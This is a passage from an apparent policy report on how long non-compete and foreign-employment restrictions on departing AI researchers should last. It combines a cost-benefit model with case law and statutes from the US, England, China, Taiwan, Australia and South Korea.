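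A restriction is justified only if qV/c exceeds about 1.44 times the half-life, which is about six months when the half-life is four months. For many junior staff, qV/c would probably be lower than that.

**The body that sets a restriction may not bear its full cost.** An employer that bears only a tenth of c will act as if qV/c were 500 months when it is 50. For a secret with a four-month half-life, it will choose a restriction of about 26 months, when the best length is 12.5. For one with a 36-month half-life, it will choose 118 months, when the best length is zero. A government that orders someone not to travel may bear even less of the cost.

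Employers pay something for long restrictions. *Trade Secrets, Firm-Specific Human Capital, and Optimal Contracting* points out that workers who face a longer "cooling off" period must receive more compensation in their contracts. Shi (2023) found in *Optimal Regulation of Noncompete Contracts* that US executives with non-competes started on 13 per cent higher pay than those without, but their pay then grew more slowly.

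Higher pay doesn't remove the problem, because future employers bear part of the cost. In Shi's model, a company and its worker can agree on a long non-compete and then make the next employer pay to end it early. As a result, some workers never move to jobs where they would be more productive. About 64 per cent of the executives in Shi's data had non-competes, which lasted 19 months on average (the match with Holt's best limit is a coincidence). Shi calculated that the best cap for society would be 1.5 months, close to a complete ban.

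Shi's model weighs job mobility against companies' investment in their staff but leaves out secrecy, so 1.5 months is not a recommendation for people with AI secrets. The model does show how far a freely agreed restriction can exceed the best length. The remedy is to make the decision-maker count all of c or pay more of it, which would usually shorten the restriction.

### Fixed terms, tiers and events

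A fixed term is the simplest to run. If qV/c is 50 months, a standard 12-month limit comes within two months' worth of the lowest possible total for every half-life in the first table, so an employer could use it for secrets with quite different half-lives and lose little.

Deciding whom to restrict matters more than choosing between nine months and fifteen, because using one length for people with different stakes would lose much more. If qV/c is only 5 months and the half-life is four months, it is best not to restrict the person at all, which leaves an expected loss of 5. A 12-month limit would raise the total to nearly 13. If qV/c is 500 months, the same limit leaves a total of about 75, while the best length of 26 months would reduce it to about 31.

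Tiered terms set a different length for each class of knowledge. An employer might set eight months for data proportions and a year for training methods, and rely on a confidentiality duty for everything else. Staff could see in advance how a new project would affect their next job. But most people know things from more than one class, which makes tiered terms difficult to apply.

US classification rules deal with the same problem in documents. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) requires a document that draws on several classified sources to carry the longest period among them. That is reasonable for a document, which is easy to store, but the same rule could keep a person out of the whole industry because she knows one item that stays sensitive for a long time. It is better to let each part of the limit end separately, as in Holt's narrowing limit.

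Tiers also give employers a reason to put everything in the longest class. The same order forbids officials to classify information in order to restrain competition. Employers have a much stronger motive than officials to do this, so someone else should check their choice of class.

An event-based term ends when a specified event happens, such as the publication of the method. If everyone could see when a secret stopped being useful, a term that ended then would be by far the best kind. For a four-month half-life with qV/c at 50, it would last just under six months on average and leave no expected loss, whereas the best fixed term has a total cost equivalent to 18 months of restriction. The event-based term would do better because it would release people as soon as their secrets stopped being useful, though about one restriction in eight would still last more than a year.

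For a 36-month half-life, even a perfectly timed event would not help, because the restriction would last 52 months on average to prevent a loss worth 50 months.

In practice, a rival may learn a method without telling anyone, and the restriction would then continue with nothing left to protect. A final date limits how long this can last. If people notice only half the time that a method is no longer secret, and the restriction ends at 12.5 months at the latest, the total is about 15, which is still better than a fixed term. Executive Order 13526 similarly prohibits keeping information classified indefinitely.

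Companies would be mistaken to copy the order's rule that an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information. A government may have reasons not to confirm a leak, but a company has little reason to keep an engineer out of work over a method that all its competitors can read. If only one competitor has the method, the restriction may still keep it from the others.

The event that ends a restriction should be something the employee can also observe, and preferably something the employer can't delay. "When anyone publishes a test of this architecture at similar scale" is much better than "When the information ceases to be commercially sensitive," which meets neither condition. An employer that wants to continue past the final date should have to justify the restriction again. Similarly, under the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, officials who extend a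 classification period must ensure that the information still meets the standard for classification and make reasonable attempts to notify everyone known to hold it.

Holt's limit could combine all three forms. The broad part would end on 30 September 2027, or earlier if someone published the data proportions or her old employer stopped using them. The employer would have to tell her if it stopped. The narrow part would end when someone published a comparable architecture test, or on 30 September 2029 at the latest.

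## Limits on joining a competitor

The broad part of Karin Holt's calculated limit would bar her from working for any competing developer until 30 September 2027, nine months after she leaves her job. Whether her employer could enforce this depends mostly on where she works. It could do so in China as long as it paid her, but not in California.

### Who pays for the time away

Employees usually sign a non-compete when they join, before anyone can tell what they will know when they leave. If neither the contract nor the law requires payment, the employee bears most of the cost, and the company that would have hired her bears some of it.

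Garden leave shifts much of the cost of the restriction to the employer. The researcher may still lose money, since many researchers earn a large part of their income from bonuses and shares. Because the employer pays for every month of leave, it also has a reason to release people early if they know little that matters.

An employer can also move someone to non-sensitive work before she leaves, as Holt's did. The employer pays her full salary but gets some useful work in return. For this to work, the employer has to hear about the departure early, and an engineer who resents the move may resign at once.

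When a court grants an employer an injunction, the person restrained usually gets no salary for the work she has to turn down. US federal courts normally require the employer to put up security first, to compensate her if the order turns out to have been wrong. English courts usually ask the employer to promise to pay such damages.

Some employers add a non-compete to garden leave. If they count the restriction from the date the employee last had access to sensitive information, they should deduct the months of leave from the non-compete. A 2025 Florida law requires this day-for-day deduction for the non-competes it covers.

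### The law at the end of 2026

California voids almost every contract that stops an employee from working for a competitor. The rule is in section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, and its main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Since 2024 it has applied no matter where or when the employee signed the contract, and employees can sue an employer that tries to enforce a void clause.

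California's courts also reject the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which courts in many other states accept. The doctrine lets an employer argue that a former employee could not do a similar new job without using its secrets. Beck Reed Riden explains that a California court rejected it in 2002 because it would turn ordinary employment agreements into non-competes.

A void non-compete can still keep people in their jobs if they believe it is enforceable. *Supporting Talent Mobility and Enhancing Human Capital* (Lemley and Lobel, 2021) reported that Californian employers used non-competes about as often as employers elsewhere, even though they were void there. California has since made it unlawful to include them in employment contracts.

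In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal agency that enforces competition law, issued a rule that would have banned nearly all non-competes. Federal judges blocked it before it took effect, and in September 2025 the FTC voted 3–1 to drop its appeals. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), the FTC's chairman objected that the rule would have extinguished thirty million existing contracts and overridden the laws of all fifty states. The agency removed the rule from the federal regulations in February 2026 (FTC, 2026). It now acts against individual employers whose non-competes it considers unfair, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC Rule Abandoned* (2025).

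How long a non-compete can last in the United States depends mainly on state law, which varies widely. Florida's 2025 law allows up to four years for certain high earners, while a similar employee in California can join a competitor immediately after leaving.

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a federal law that applies in every state, a court may restrain someone who threatens to misuse a secret but may not stop a person from taking a job. It may place conditions on the job only if there is evidence of threatened misuse, and what the person knows is not enough by itself. An inventory like Holt's could help a court decide which work to restrict, but it would not be evidence of threatened misuse.

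English courts treat a non-compete as unenforceable unless the employer shows that it is reasonable. The law sets no maximum length, and employers need not pay the former employee while the restriction runs. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025), six months is typical and courts are likely to accept more than twelve only in exceptional circumstances. A court can sometimes delete words from a clause that is too restrictive, but it will not replace twelve months with six, so an employer that asks for too much may end up with no restriction.

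Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026) notes that sensitive knowledge can be hard to separate from an employee's experience. It adds that a time-limited non-compete may then be justified if a confidentiality duty would not give enough protection. Holt's knowledge of the failed architecture test is a good example of such knowledge.

British law is likely to change. In 2023 the government of the day promised a three-month cap but never enacted it. The 2025 working paper was a consultation on a cap, a complete ban, and a ban for people earning below a salary threshold. On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to legislate, and the government repeated the promise in its autumn Budget. It expects to set out the details in early 2027.

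Financial and consulting groups want non-competes reformed rather than abolished, according to Ingham's *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* (2026). *The Government Renews Its Pledge To Restrict Non-compete Clauses* (2026) reports that employer clients surveyed by the law firm Mishcon de Reya most often wanted no change, and that their favourite reform was a cap of six or twelve months. Some technology company founders, by contrast, complained to the government about long notice periods and garden leave as well as non-competes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *PM Announces Plans To Restrict The Use Of Non-competes* (2026) suggests that ministers might also cap notice periods, so that employers cannot use long garden leave to get around a new law. It also notes that Burnham criticised unpaid restrictions, although the working paper had not asked about compulsory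 pay.

A six-month cap would harm Holt's employer less than it might fear. If the six months began when she left, they would end on 30 June 2027, nine months after she last saw the data proportions. With a four-month half-life, the proportions would then have about a one in five chance of still being useful to a rival, compared with one in eight after the full twelve months. The department warns that employers and workers might treat any cap as a standard length and assume that everything below it is enforceable. That would leave most AI staff worse off, because they know nothing that justifies even six months.

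China limits non-competes to two years. Its Labour Contract Law allows them only for senior managers, senior technical staff and others who owe a confidentiality duty, and requires the employer to pay compensation every month. If the contract sets no amount, courts generally award 30 per cent of the person's average pay over the previous year. An employee whose former employer fails to pay for three months can ask a court to end the restriction. In 2025 the labour ministry recommended paying at least 30 per cent, and at least 50 per cent if the restriction lasts longer than a year. These rules apply to private contracts and do not limit what the Chinese state may require of the same person.

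| Place | Longest non-compete | Pay while it runs |
|---|---|---|
| California | None for ordinary employees | Does not arise |
| Florida | Four years for certain high earners | Required on garden leave only |
| England | No fixed maximum, but rarely over 12 months | Not required |
| China | Two years | Required |
| Taiwan | Two years | Required, at least half of salary |

The narrow part of Holt's limit would keep her away from architectures like the failed one until September 2029, nine months longer than the maximum in China. An English court would probably reject it too. Her employer would have to rely on her promise of confidentiality for most of that time.

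### Terms at AI companies and trading firms

The best-known non-competes in AI are those of London-based Google DeepMind. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* reports that DeepMind has used them to keep some staff from joining rivals for months after they resign, especially people on important projects such as its Gemini models. Some senior researchers faced a full year of paid garden leave. One former employee asked who would want to hire someone who could not start for a year, which they called "forever in AI". Google told Business Insider, which first reported the terms, that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

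A twelve-month restriction is close to the calculated limit for a secret with a four-month half-life, but only if the stakes are high. DeepMind has not published how it decides between six-month and twelve-month restrictions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the length depends on what people know or only on their seniority.

DeepMind also holds back some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI for six months, according to Fortune (2026). If a method is safe to publish after six months, protecting it doesn't seem to justify keeping its inventor from working for a year. However, the inventor may also know newer methods, and DeepMind presumably never submits its most valuable ones for publication.

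The restrictions have not stopped DeepMind's staff from joining its competitors. Of the people who left in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI, according to figures from the research firm Zeki cited by Fortune. The figures do not show how many had non-competes or how long they waited.

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have their headquarters in California and cannot enforce non-competes against their staff there. They have to rely on confidentiality agreements, limiting who sees what, and paying people enough to stay.

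Quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to decide what to buy and sell, have much longer experience of paying people to wait. Their contracts commonly bar departing researchers and traders from joining competitors for six months to two years, usually on base salary. Some contracts set only a maximum and let the firm choose the length when the person resigns. The firm can then pay for a short wait if the person's methods will stop making money within months, and a longer one if they will stay profitable for longer. This seems better than fixing the length years in advance, provided the firm has to pay for whatever length it chooses.

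A trading strategy can become less profitable when a competitor learns it, because two firms making the same trade leave less profit for each other. In 2024 the trading firm Jane Street sued a competitor, Millennium, over two traders who had moved there with knowledge of a strategy for Indian options. Jane Street said the strategy had earned about $1 billion the year before and that its profits fell by about half soon after the traders moved. The companies settled that December, so no court decided whether the traders were to blame. An AI method usually remains useful after a competitor learns it. A developer that found a cheaper way to train models would lose its advantage, but it could still train its own models just as cheaply. Trading firms may therefore have more reason than AI developers to pay for long waits, even when their secrets go out of date equally fast.

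### How judges have set the length

In two New York cases from the early years of the commercial internet, judges considered how quickly the industry was changing. In DoubleClick v. Henderson (1997), an internet advertising company wanted to stop two executives from competing with it for a year. They had planned a rival business while still employed there, and the court found that they had misused the company's secrets. But it barred them for only six months, because internet advertising was changing so quickly that their knowledge would lose most of its value within a year.

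In EarthWeb v. Schlack (1999), a website publisher tried to enforce a twelve-month non-compete against Mark Schlack, who had been in charge of its content. The judge refused to restrain him at all. He thought a year away from internet work was "several generations, if not an eternity", because Schlack's success depended on keeping up with daily changes. The judge also found little evidence that Schlack had taken anything, and doubted whether the clause covered his new job.

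Both judges inferred how long a secret would stay valuable from the pace of its industry. That inference is often sensible, but some secrets can stay valuable for a long time even in a fast-moving industry, such as the result of an experiment that nobody wants to pay to repeat. An employer that asks for twelve months in such an industry should therefore explain which secret will last that long and why. An employee can answer with evidence about that secret, for example that two competitors have already published something similar.

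Once someone has misused a trade secret, US courts have a more precise way to decide how long a restriction should last. Nearly every state has adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law. Under the Act, an injunction ends when the information is no longer secret, but a court may extend it for a reasonable time to remove any commercial advantage gained from the misuse. Lawyers call this the lead-time rule. The court estimates how long the rival would have needed to learn the secret through its own research or by taking the product apart, and bars the rival from using the secret for about that long.

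Lamb-Weston v. McCain (1991) applied the rule to a blade that cut potatoes into curls. Lamb-Weston had developed the blade, and its competitor McCain hired a contractor who had worked on it. A federal court in Oregon found that McCain had probably misused Lamb-Weston's secrets and barred McCain from making or selling anything produced with its own spiral blade, anywhere in the world, for eight months. McCain appealed, partly because it considered the order too broad. The appeal court upheld the order because eight months was a fair estimate of the head start, and a ban limited to one country would have let McCain use that head start elsewhere.

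Suppose Holt tells a new employer about her old team's change to the training rule, and an expert concludes that the new employer would have needed five months to find it. A court applying the lead-time rule could bar the new employer from using the method in training runs for five months. If the new employer had already spent three months on a similar idea, a two-month bar might be enough. Holt could keep her job either way, because the order would restrict only the use of the method.

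The lead-time rule applies only after someone proves misuse, which is hard to do inside an AI company. Lead time can sometimes supply the proof. Beck Reed Riden describes a 2019 case in which WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused a competitor of using its code. The competitor had demonstrated its driving abilities ten weeks after an employee left WeRide, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the court decides the case. In AI, several companies often release similar abilities within weeks of each other, so a suspiciously quick result would be much harder to recognise.

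### Disputes over AI and chip staff

Few courts have restrained AI or chip specialists from working for a competitor, and the lengths they chose don't follow a common method.

| Dispute | Restraint | Length |
|---|---|---|
| xAI v. Li | No generative-AI work at a competitor | Until deletion of xAI's files; the order itself ran for 35 days unless extended |
| Two AI data companies, 2026 | No use or disclosure of the plaintiff's information | Preliminary |
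| TSMC v. Lo | None reported | – |
| TSMC v. Liang | No work for Samsung | Until the end of 2015 |

The order against Xuechen Li is an odd precedent because it came from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, a state where non-competes are void. Li was accused of copying files, so the court had more to consider than what he remembered. The order also barred him only from generative AI work, leaving him free to do other work at OpenAI. Its terms may partly reflect his lawyer's position. According to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), the lawyer conceded at the hearing that the judge would issue a temporary order and concentrated on Li's right not to incriminate himself.

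The order lasted only 35 days, but it led OpenAI to withdraw Li's job offer. It also weakened xAI's separate case against OpenAI. Beck Reed Riden points out that because Li never started work at OpenAI, xAI could not argue that the company had used what he allegedly took. Bloomberg Government reported that when the judge dismissed that case for the second time, she did not let xAI amend it again.

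In April 2026 a federal judge in California issued a different kind of order in a dispute between two companies that label data for AI developers. One had interviewed and then hired the other's employee, allegedly obtaining confidential information in the process. The order barred the defendants from using, disclosing or destroying that information, according to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026). The reported terms restrict what the defendants can do with the information, not where the employee can work, so they fit California law better than the order against Li.

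TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has twice gone to court over senior staff who joined a competitor. Lo Wei-jen, a senior vice president, retired on 27 July 2025 and joined Intel almost immediately, according to Chen, in *TSMC sues ex-SVP for allegedly taking secrets to Intel*. Five days before he retired, TSMC's general counsel reminded him of his non-compete and asked about his plans. He said he would join an academic institution, according to a TSMC statement quoted by Tom's Hardware. Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel* (2025) reported that TSMC sued him in November, relying on the non-compete and alleging a high likelihood that he had leaked secrets. Intel has said it has no reason to believe the allegations have merit.

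TSMC does not appear to have won an order stopping Lo from working at Intel. Taiwan caps employees' non-competes at two years. If that cap covers an executive of his rank, his obligation will end by July 2027, so a judgment after that date could award damages but could not enforce the non-compete. An employer that relies on a short restriction has to ask for an interim order quickly, because the restriction can expire before the court decides the case.

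The earlier dispute shows that a court can bar someone from working for a competitor even after a non-compete has ended. Liang Mong-song, a leading TSMC researcher, left in February 2009 with a two-year non-compete. He soon began teaching at a South Korean university with close ties to Samsung, and joined Samsung in 2011, after the two years were over. TSMC sued, and in 2014 Taiwan's Intellectual Property Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in August 2015.

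That restraint ended nearly seven years after Liang left TSMC and almost five years after his non-compete ran out. The court could go beyond the contract because it relied on trade secret law and on evidence that he had probably passed on secrets. But the order came very late to protect TSMC, since Liang had been at Samsung for about three years by then and had probably already shared whatever TSMC knowledge he was going to share there. His case is not good evidence that chip secrets justify seven-year restrictions, because the length resulted as much from slow litigation as from what he knew.

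### What non-competes do to jobs, pay and innovation

Economists have learned most about non-competes from places that suddenly changed their law. In 1985 Michigan repealed its ban on non-competes, apparently by accident, in a wider reform of competition law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patents to track inventors between employers, and compared Michigan with states that still refused to enforce non-competes. After the repeal, Michigan's inventors became about 8 per cent less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in those states. For inventors who specialised in a narrow field, the fall was about 16 per cent.

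Hawaii made the opposite change in 2015, when it banned non-competes for technology workers. *Locked In?* (2017), a study by Balasubramanian and colleagues that Lemley and Lobel cite, found that job changes in the sector rose by 11 per cent and the pay of new hires by 4 per cent. If ten in a hundred technology workers had been changing jobs each year, about eleven would do so after the ban. Lemley and Lobel were campaigning for a national ban, but the study used government records of jobs and pay to compare Hawaii's technology workers with similar workers unaffected by the ban.

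The evidence on innovation is less settled. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) examined changes in state law over more than two decades. It found that a typical change that made these agreements easier to enforce cut patenting by 16 to 19 per cent over the following ten years. One likely reason is that people who cannot change jobs carry fewer ideas between companies.

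Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation. A company that can no longer stop people from leaving might patent a method it would otherwise have kept secret, so patent counts could rise without any new invention. Johnson and colleagues checked whether stricter enforcement merely reduced the number of low-value patents and concluded that real innovation had fallen.

Employers reply that they would invest less in research and tell their staff less if anyone could leave for a competitor the next day. Some evidence supports them. *Consider This* (Starr, 2019) compared occupations that use non-competes heavily with occupations that rarely do, in states that enforce them to different degrees. Moving from no enforcement to average enforcement was associated with 14 per cent more training but 4 per cent lower hourly pay, so workers seem to have paid for at least part of that training themselves.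 *Do Non-Competition Agreements Lead Firms to Pursue Risky R&D Projects?* (Conti, 2014) found that companies took on riskier research where states enforced non-competes more strictly. The Department for Business and Trade also cites an FTC analysis in which a national ban on non-competes would reduce research spending by between 0 and 8.1 per cent.

The largest American AI developers are evidence against this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic grew in San Francisco and spend enormous sums on research, even though engineers at either company can leave for the other. The companies might spend even more if they could enforce non-competes, but they clearly don't need them to invest. Anthropic would also have been harder to start under strict non-compete rules, since its founders came from OpenAI.

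The department expects some employers to respond to a ban by sharing less information within the company, strengthening their confidentiality clauses, or taking back deferred pay from people who join a competitor. Sharing less may improve security, but it slows research. Taking back deferred pay can keep someone in their job as effectively as a non-compete, so the department would have to watch for substitutes.

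None of these studies is a sufficient basis for deciding how long to restrict an AI specialist. They compare places that enforce non-competes strictly with places that enforce them loosely or not at all, and do not show whether six months does less harm than twelve. They also average over thousands of workers, most of whom know no secret worth protecting. The Michigan result suggests that specialists lose more freedom than other inventors, and AI researchers are very specialised. But if one person in a few hundred could give away a method that decides which company leads the industry, the damage from the leak would hardly show in an average.

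The outcomes studied also fit AI poorly. Patent counts leave out the training methods that AI companies neither patent nor publish. Pay and mobility figures don't measure harm to national security, which falls on people outside the employment contract. Only a few companies can train the largest models. If all of them used non-competes, a researcher who resigned might have nowhere to do similar work, whereas an engineer in Michigan could still look for a job in another industry or state.

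DeepMind could provide much more relevant evidence than any of these studies, because it employs researchers in both London, where it can enforce a non-compete, and California, where it can't. A study could compare how often the two groups leave, what they earn and how soon their methods turn up elsewhere, although the groups are small and may work on different things.

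## Limits on foreign employment and foreign contact

No US statute makes someone like Karin Holt wait before she works for a foreign government. The laws that impose a wait apply mostly to people who worked for the state, and the waiting periods range from one year to life. An AI developer or a legislature could borrow from these laws, but it should be more cautious about copying the waiting periods than the procedures, because governments have published little evidence to justify the periods they chose.

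### Former intelligence staff in the United States

The American ban covers more than salaried jobs. The US Code also bars people from representing, advising or providing services to a foreign government, directly or indirectly, on national security, intelligence, the military or internal security. An unpaid adviser to a state-financed company that builds military AI could therefore break the law.

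Congress arrived at this rule in stages. The first came in December 2014, when *Reporting of certain employment activities by former intelligence officers and employees* set out the two-year reporting duty, starting from the day a person left the sensitive post. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists noted that the public record did not show what incident, if any, had prompted this duty.

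In September 2021, three former members of US intelligence or military agencies agreed to pay almost $1.7 million to resolve criminal charges over hacking work for the United Arab Emirates. That case may have prompted the 30-month ban, which Congress passed in March 2022. That December, Congress added a permanent ban for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria. The Emirates is not on that list, so the employment ban would delay similar work there by only 30 months, though hacking and export laws would still apply.

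The head of an agency can waive either ban for up to five years at a time, after deciding that the job will not harm national security, and can revoke the waiver on 60 days' notice. The 30-month clock stops while a waiver is in force. If an officer leaves her post on 1 January 2026 and receives a five-year waiver on 1 July to advise an allied government, she still has 24 months of the ban left when the waiver expires in July 2031. The ban then ends in July 2033, seven and a half years after she left. Stopping the clock prevents people from waiting out the ban in a harmless job, but their knowledge becomes outdated just as quickly during the waiver.

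The procedures are better. Agencies must give a written warning to anyone who takes a post that carries the ban, and a 2022 provision requires them to explain how staff can opt out of such posts. A former officer can also ask for a written opinion on a proposed job. If Holt's employer had done the same, she would have known what restrictions came with joining the pre-training team before she accepted.

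A copy of the law *Requirements for certain employment activities by former intelligence officers and employees*, updated in April 2026, still includes the 30-month period and the six countries. Syria remains on the list, although the government Congress had in mind fell in December 2024. *Requirements for Certain Employment Activities by Former Intelligence Community Employees*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, adds that some military personnel face separate constitutional limits on foreign pay.

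### Former defence staff in Australia

Britain's Ministry of Defence warned in October 2022 that up to 30 former British military pilots had gone to train pilots for China's armed forces. Australia investigated similar recruitment of its own veterans and then passed a criminal law, the *Defence Amendment (Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets) Act 2024*.

Australia's SAMS Act covers people who used to serve full-time in the armed forces or work for the defence department or the submarine agency. They need authorisation to do paid or unpaid work for a foreign military or government body. A company counts as a government body if a foreign government controls it and gives it special legal rights or benefits. Working without authorisation carries up to 20 years in prison. Work for the UK, the US, Canada or New Zealand is exempt, according to *Safeguarding Australia’s Military Secrets (SAMS)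 Act 2024 and Defence Trade Controls*, a guide by the employers' association Ai Group.

This restriction never ends unless the minister decides otherwise. The minister has decided that it ends after one, five or ten years, depending on the kind of work a person did. The Australian Department of Defence's *Explanatory Statement, Defence (Non-foreign work restricted individual) Determination 2024* (2024) says the period runs from the day the person last did that work, which may be the day of a transfer or promotion. This is close to counting from the last-access date. For example, a media officer who left on 1 July 2024 had to wait one year. Someone who has held several posts must wait until the period for each has ended.

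The Australian Department of Defence's guidance on authorisations describes the aim as waiting until a person's knowledge has lost enough value to be a low security risk. That is the right aim, but the *Explanatory Statement, Defence (Non-foreign work restricted individual) Amendment Determination 2024*, issued that August, suggests that officials also set lengths by analogy. The department doubled the period for civilian geospatial work from five years to ten, to match similar intelligence roles. For consistency, it set a five-year period for legal officers who had previously had a period of either one year or ten. It cut the period for navy musicians from ten years to one, saying the original figure was a technical error. At the end of 2025, the official register showed no later version of the *Defence (Non-foreign work restricted individual) Determination 2024*.

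An authorisation can last up to three years. The minister must consider several factors, including what information the person had access to, and must refuse if the work would prejudice Australia's security, defence or international relations. Before refusing, the minister must give the applicant reasons, except any that are sensitive, and at least 14 days to respond. Applicants can appeal to a tribunal. They cannot apply again for authorisation to do the same job for 12 months, by which time many AI methods would be out of date.

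It is a separate offence for any Australian citizen or permanent resident to train a non-exempt foreign military or government body in military tactics or listed military technology without authorisation. The offence has no waiting period and applies whether or not the person ever held a secret.

### Designated specialists in South Korea

South Korea leaves the length of the restriction to employers. One of the two main laws, the *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2023), requires any organisation that holds "national core technology" to manage the turnover of the specialists who handle it and to sign confidentiality agreements with them. National core technology is technology that the industry minister has designated because a leak abroad could seriously harm national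 security or the economy.

The second law, the *Act on Special Measures* (2022), covers high-tech industries that the government considers strategic. An employer can ask the minister to designate particular specialists, and may then sign contracts with them that restrict moves to the same type of business overseas. The article on these contracts sets no maximum period or starting date, and doesn't require the employer to pay the specialist during the restriction. It lets the government subsidise measures to keep these specialists working in South Korea. The employer can also ask for a specialist's immigration records if the specialist consents or there is serious concern about a leak abroad.

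Neither law makes it a crime merely to take a foreign job. A specialist who breaks the contract faces a civil claim from the employer, and she faces criminal penalties only if she leaks the technology. The second law punishes leaks more severely than the older one, according to the legal publisher Chambers' *Korea Implements New Act on Special Measures for Strengthening and Protecting Competitiveness*. In July 2025 the maximum fine for leaking national core technology rose from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion (about $4.7 million), according to Financial News' *National Core Technology Leakage Fine 1.5 Billion → 6.5 Billion* (2025). *Espionage Law Amendment in 70 Years* (2026), by the law firm Yoon & Yang, reports that the crime of espionage was also widened, from 13 September 2026, to cover activities involving foreign entities.

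| | United States | Australia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Holders of designated intelligence posts | Former defence staff | Designated specialists who sign a contract |
| Work restricted | Security-related work for foreign governments | Any work for foreign militaries or governments, except four countries | Moves to the same type of business overseas |
| Length | 30 months; permanent for six countries | 1, 5 or 10 years by role | Set by contract |
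| Count starts | On leaving the designated post | When the person last did that work | Set by contract |
| Permission | Waiver of up to five years, renewable | Authorisation of up to three years | From the employer |
| Maximum prison term for taking the job | 5 years | 20 years | None |

### Whether these periods would suit AI staff

A ban on foreign government work can reasonably last longer than a non-compete, because most people lose little by it. Suppose Holt is a tenth as likely to pass on her data proportions (item 4) through work for a foreign government as through a job with a competitor, and that a ban on such work burdens her a fiftieth as much as a ban on joining competitors. The ratio qV/c is then 250 months instead of 50. With a half-life of four months, the best length is about 22 months, compared with 12.5 for the non-compete. For the architecture test (item 6), which has a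 36-month half-life, it is nearly seven years, compared with zero.

The answer is very different for a colleague who knows the same things but was born in China and hopes to move back to care for her parents. The ban might harm her half as much as being shut out of the industry. If she is no more likely than Holt to leak the secret, qV/c is 10 months and the best length for the data proportions is about three months. But she may be more likely to take a job that would draw on the secret. If that made a leak ten times as likely, the best length would be about 16 months. The estimate of how likely she is to leak the secret should depend on the jobs she is considering. Treating her birthplace as evidence of disloyalty would inflate it.

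The same formula can test the statutory periods. Thirty months can be the best length only if the expected loss is worth at least 82 months of the restriction, and ten years only if it is worth at least 326 months. Such figures are plausible for someone who knows the names of secret informants, but much less plausible for most engineers who know how a company trained last year's model. A permanent ban would make sense only for a secret that never goes out of date, and what an engineer remembers about training methods rarely includes one.

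### Conferences, recruiters and relatives

Choosing a length for contact limits is harder than choosing one for employment limits. A job has a start date and an employer, and it usually lasts long enough for someone to notice it, while a contact may be a single conversation over dinner. A limit that bars Holt only from revealing secrets adds nothing to her confidentiality duty. Barring her from any discussion of generative AI, as the order against Xuechen Li barred him from discussing it with staff of xAI's competitors, stops much innocent talk for every leak it prevents.

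The risk from a contact may also grow as the secret gets older. An intelligence officer posing as a consultant can spend years befriending someone who knows the secret before asking for anything. A twelve-month limit on meeting him would delay the officer but would not warn that person about him.

The burden differs so much between kinds of contact that one length cannot suit them all.

Of the forms of foreign contact, paid advice is the closest to employment. Some firms pay specialists by the hour to answer clients' questions, and the specialist may never learn who the client is. A limit on foreign employment is easy to evade if paid advice is still allowed, so the limits on both should end on the same date.

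Conferences are a poor target for limits on foreign contact, because researchers use them to learn what others have already published. Holt could hardly keep up with her field without them. She can attend the talks and still decline a private conversation about large-scale training.

Co-authors exchange drafts and failed results for months, which gives them more chances to reveal a secret by accident. It might be reasonable to limit a researcher's new joint projects with a particular foreign institution on subjects in her inventory, for as long as those subjects stay on it. Work the co-authors have already made public needs no limit.

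A recruiter's approach is worth reporting even if the person turns it down, because it may help a security service learn whom a foreign state is targeting. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, said in 2023 that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in the UK through professional networking sites.

Nobody should have to stop speaking to a parent or a brother for a year because they know a training method. That would cause great hardship, and the conversations would rarely leak a secret. If a relative works for a foreign intelligence service, the employer should deal with that before giving the person access.

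Security Executive Agent Directive 3, in force since June 2017, already requires US clearance holders to report unofficial contact with foreign intelligence services. They must also report continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection, personal obligation or intimacy, and contacts in which they exchange personal information. They do not have to report casual public contact. People with the highest clearances must also report foreign business interests, bank accounts and property. Everyone covered by the directive must report private foreign travel in advance.

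These duties apply to people who have access to classified information or hold a sensitive position, so they generally end when the person loses both, but the confidentiality agreement that clearance holders sign lasts for life. A former intelligence officer may have to report a foreign job ten years after leaving, but not a foreign friend. That seems about right, because having to report a friend would be much more intrusive.

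### Banning the work or requiring a report

A reporting duty does little to stop someone who has decided to sell secrets, since she will not report the job. The duty may still help to convict her, because hiding the job becomes an offence in itself. Reports also alert the authorities to jobs that honest people accept without seeing the risk.

Reporting is a light burden, so it can reasonably last longer than a ban. The US requires former officers to report when they accept a job and every year afterwards, but by then the first disclosures may already have happened. Requiring notice a month before they start the job would let an agency object or set conditions.

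Reports would also provide evidence that nobody now has when setting these lengths. US law requires the Director of National Intelligence to tell Congress each year how many former staff hold security-related jobs with foreign governments, which governments employ them, and what work they do. Similar figures for AI staff would show how often people take the jobs that a ban is meant to prevent. They would not show how many of those people leaked anything, but they would give an upper limit on q, and even that would be an improvement.

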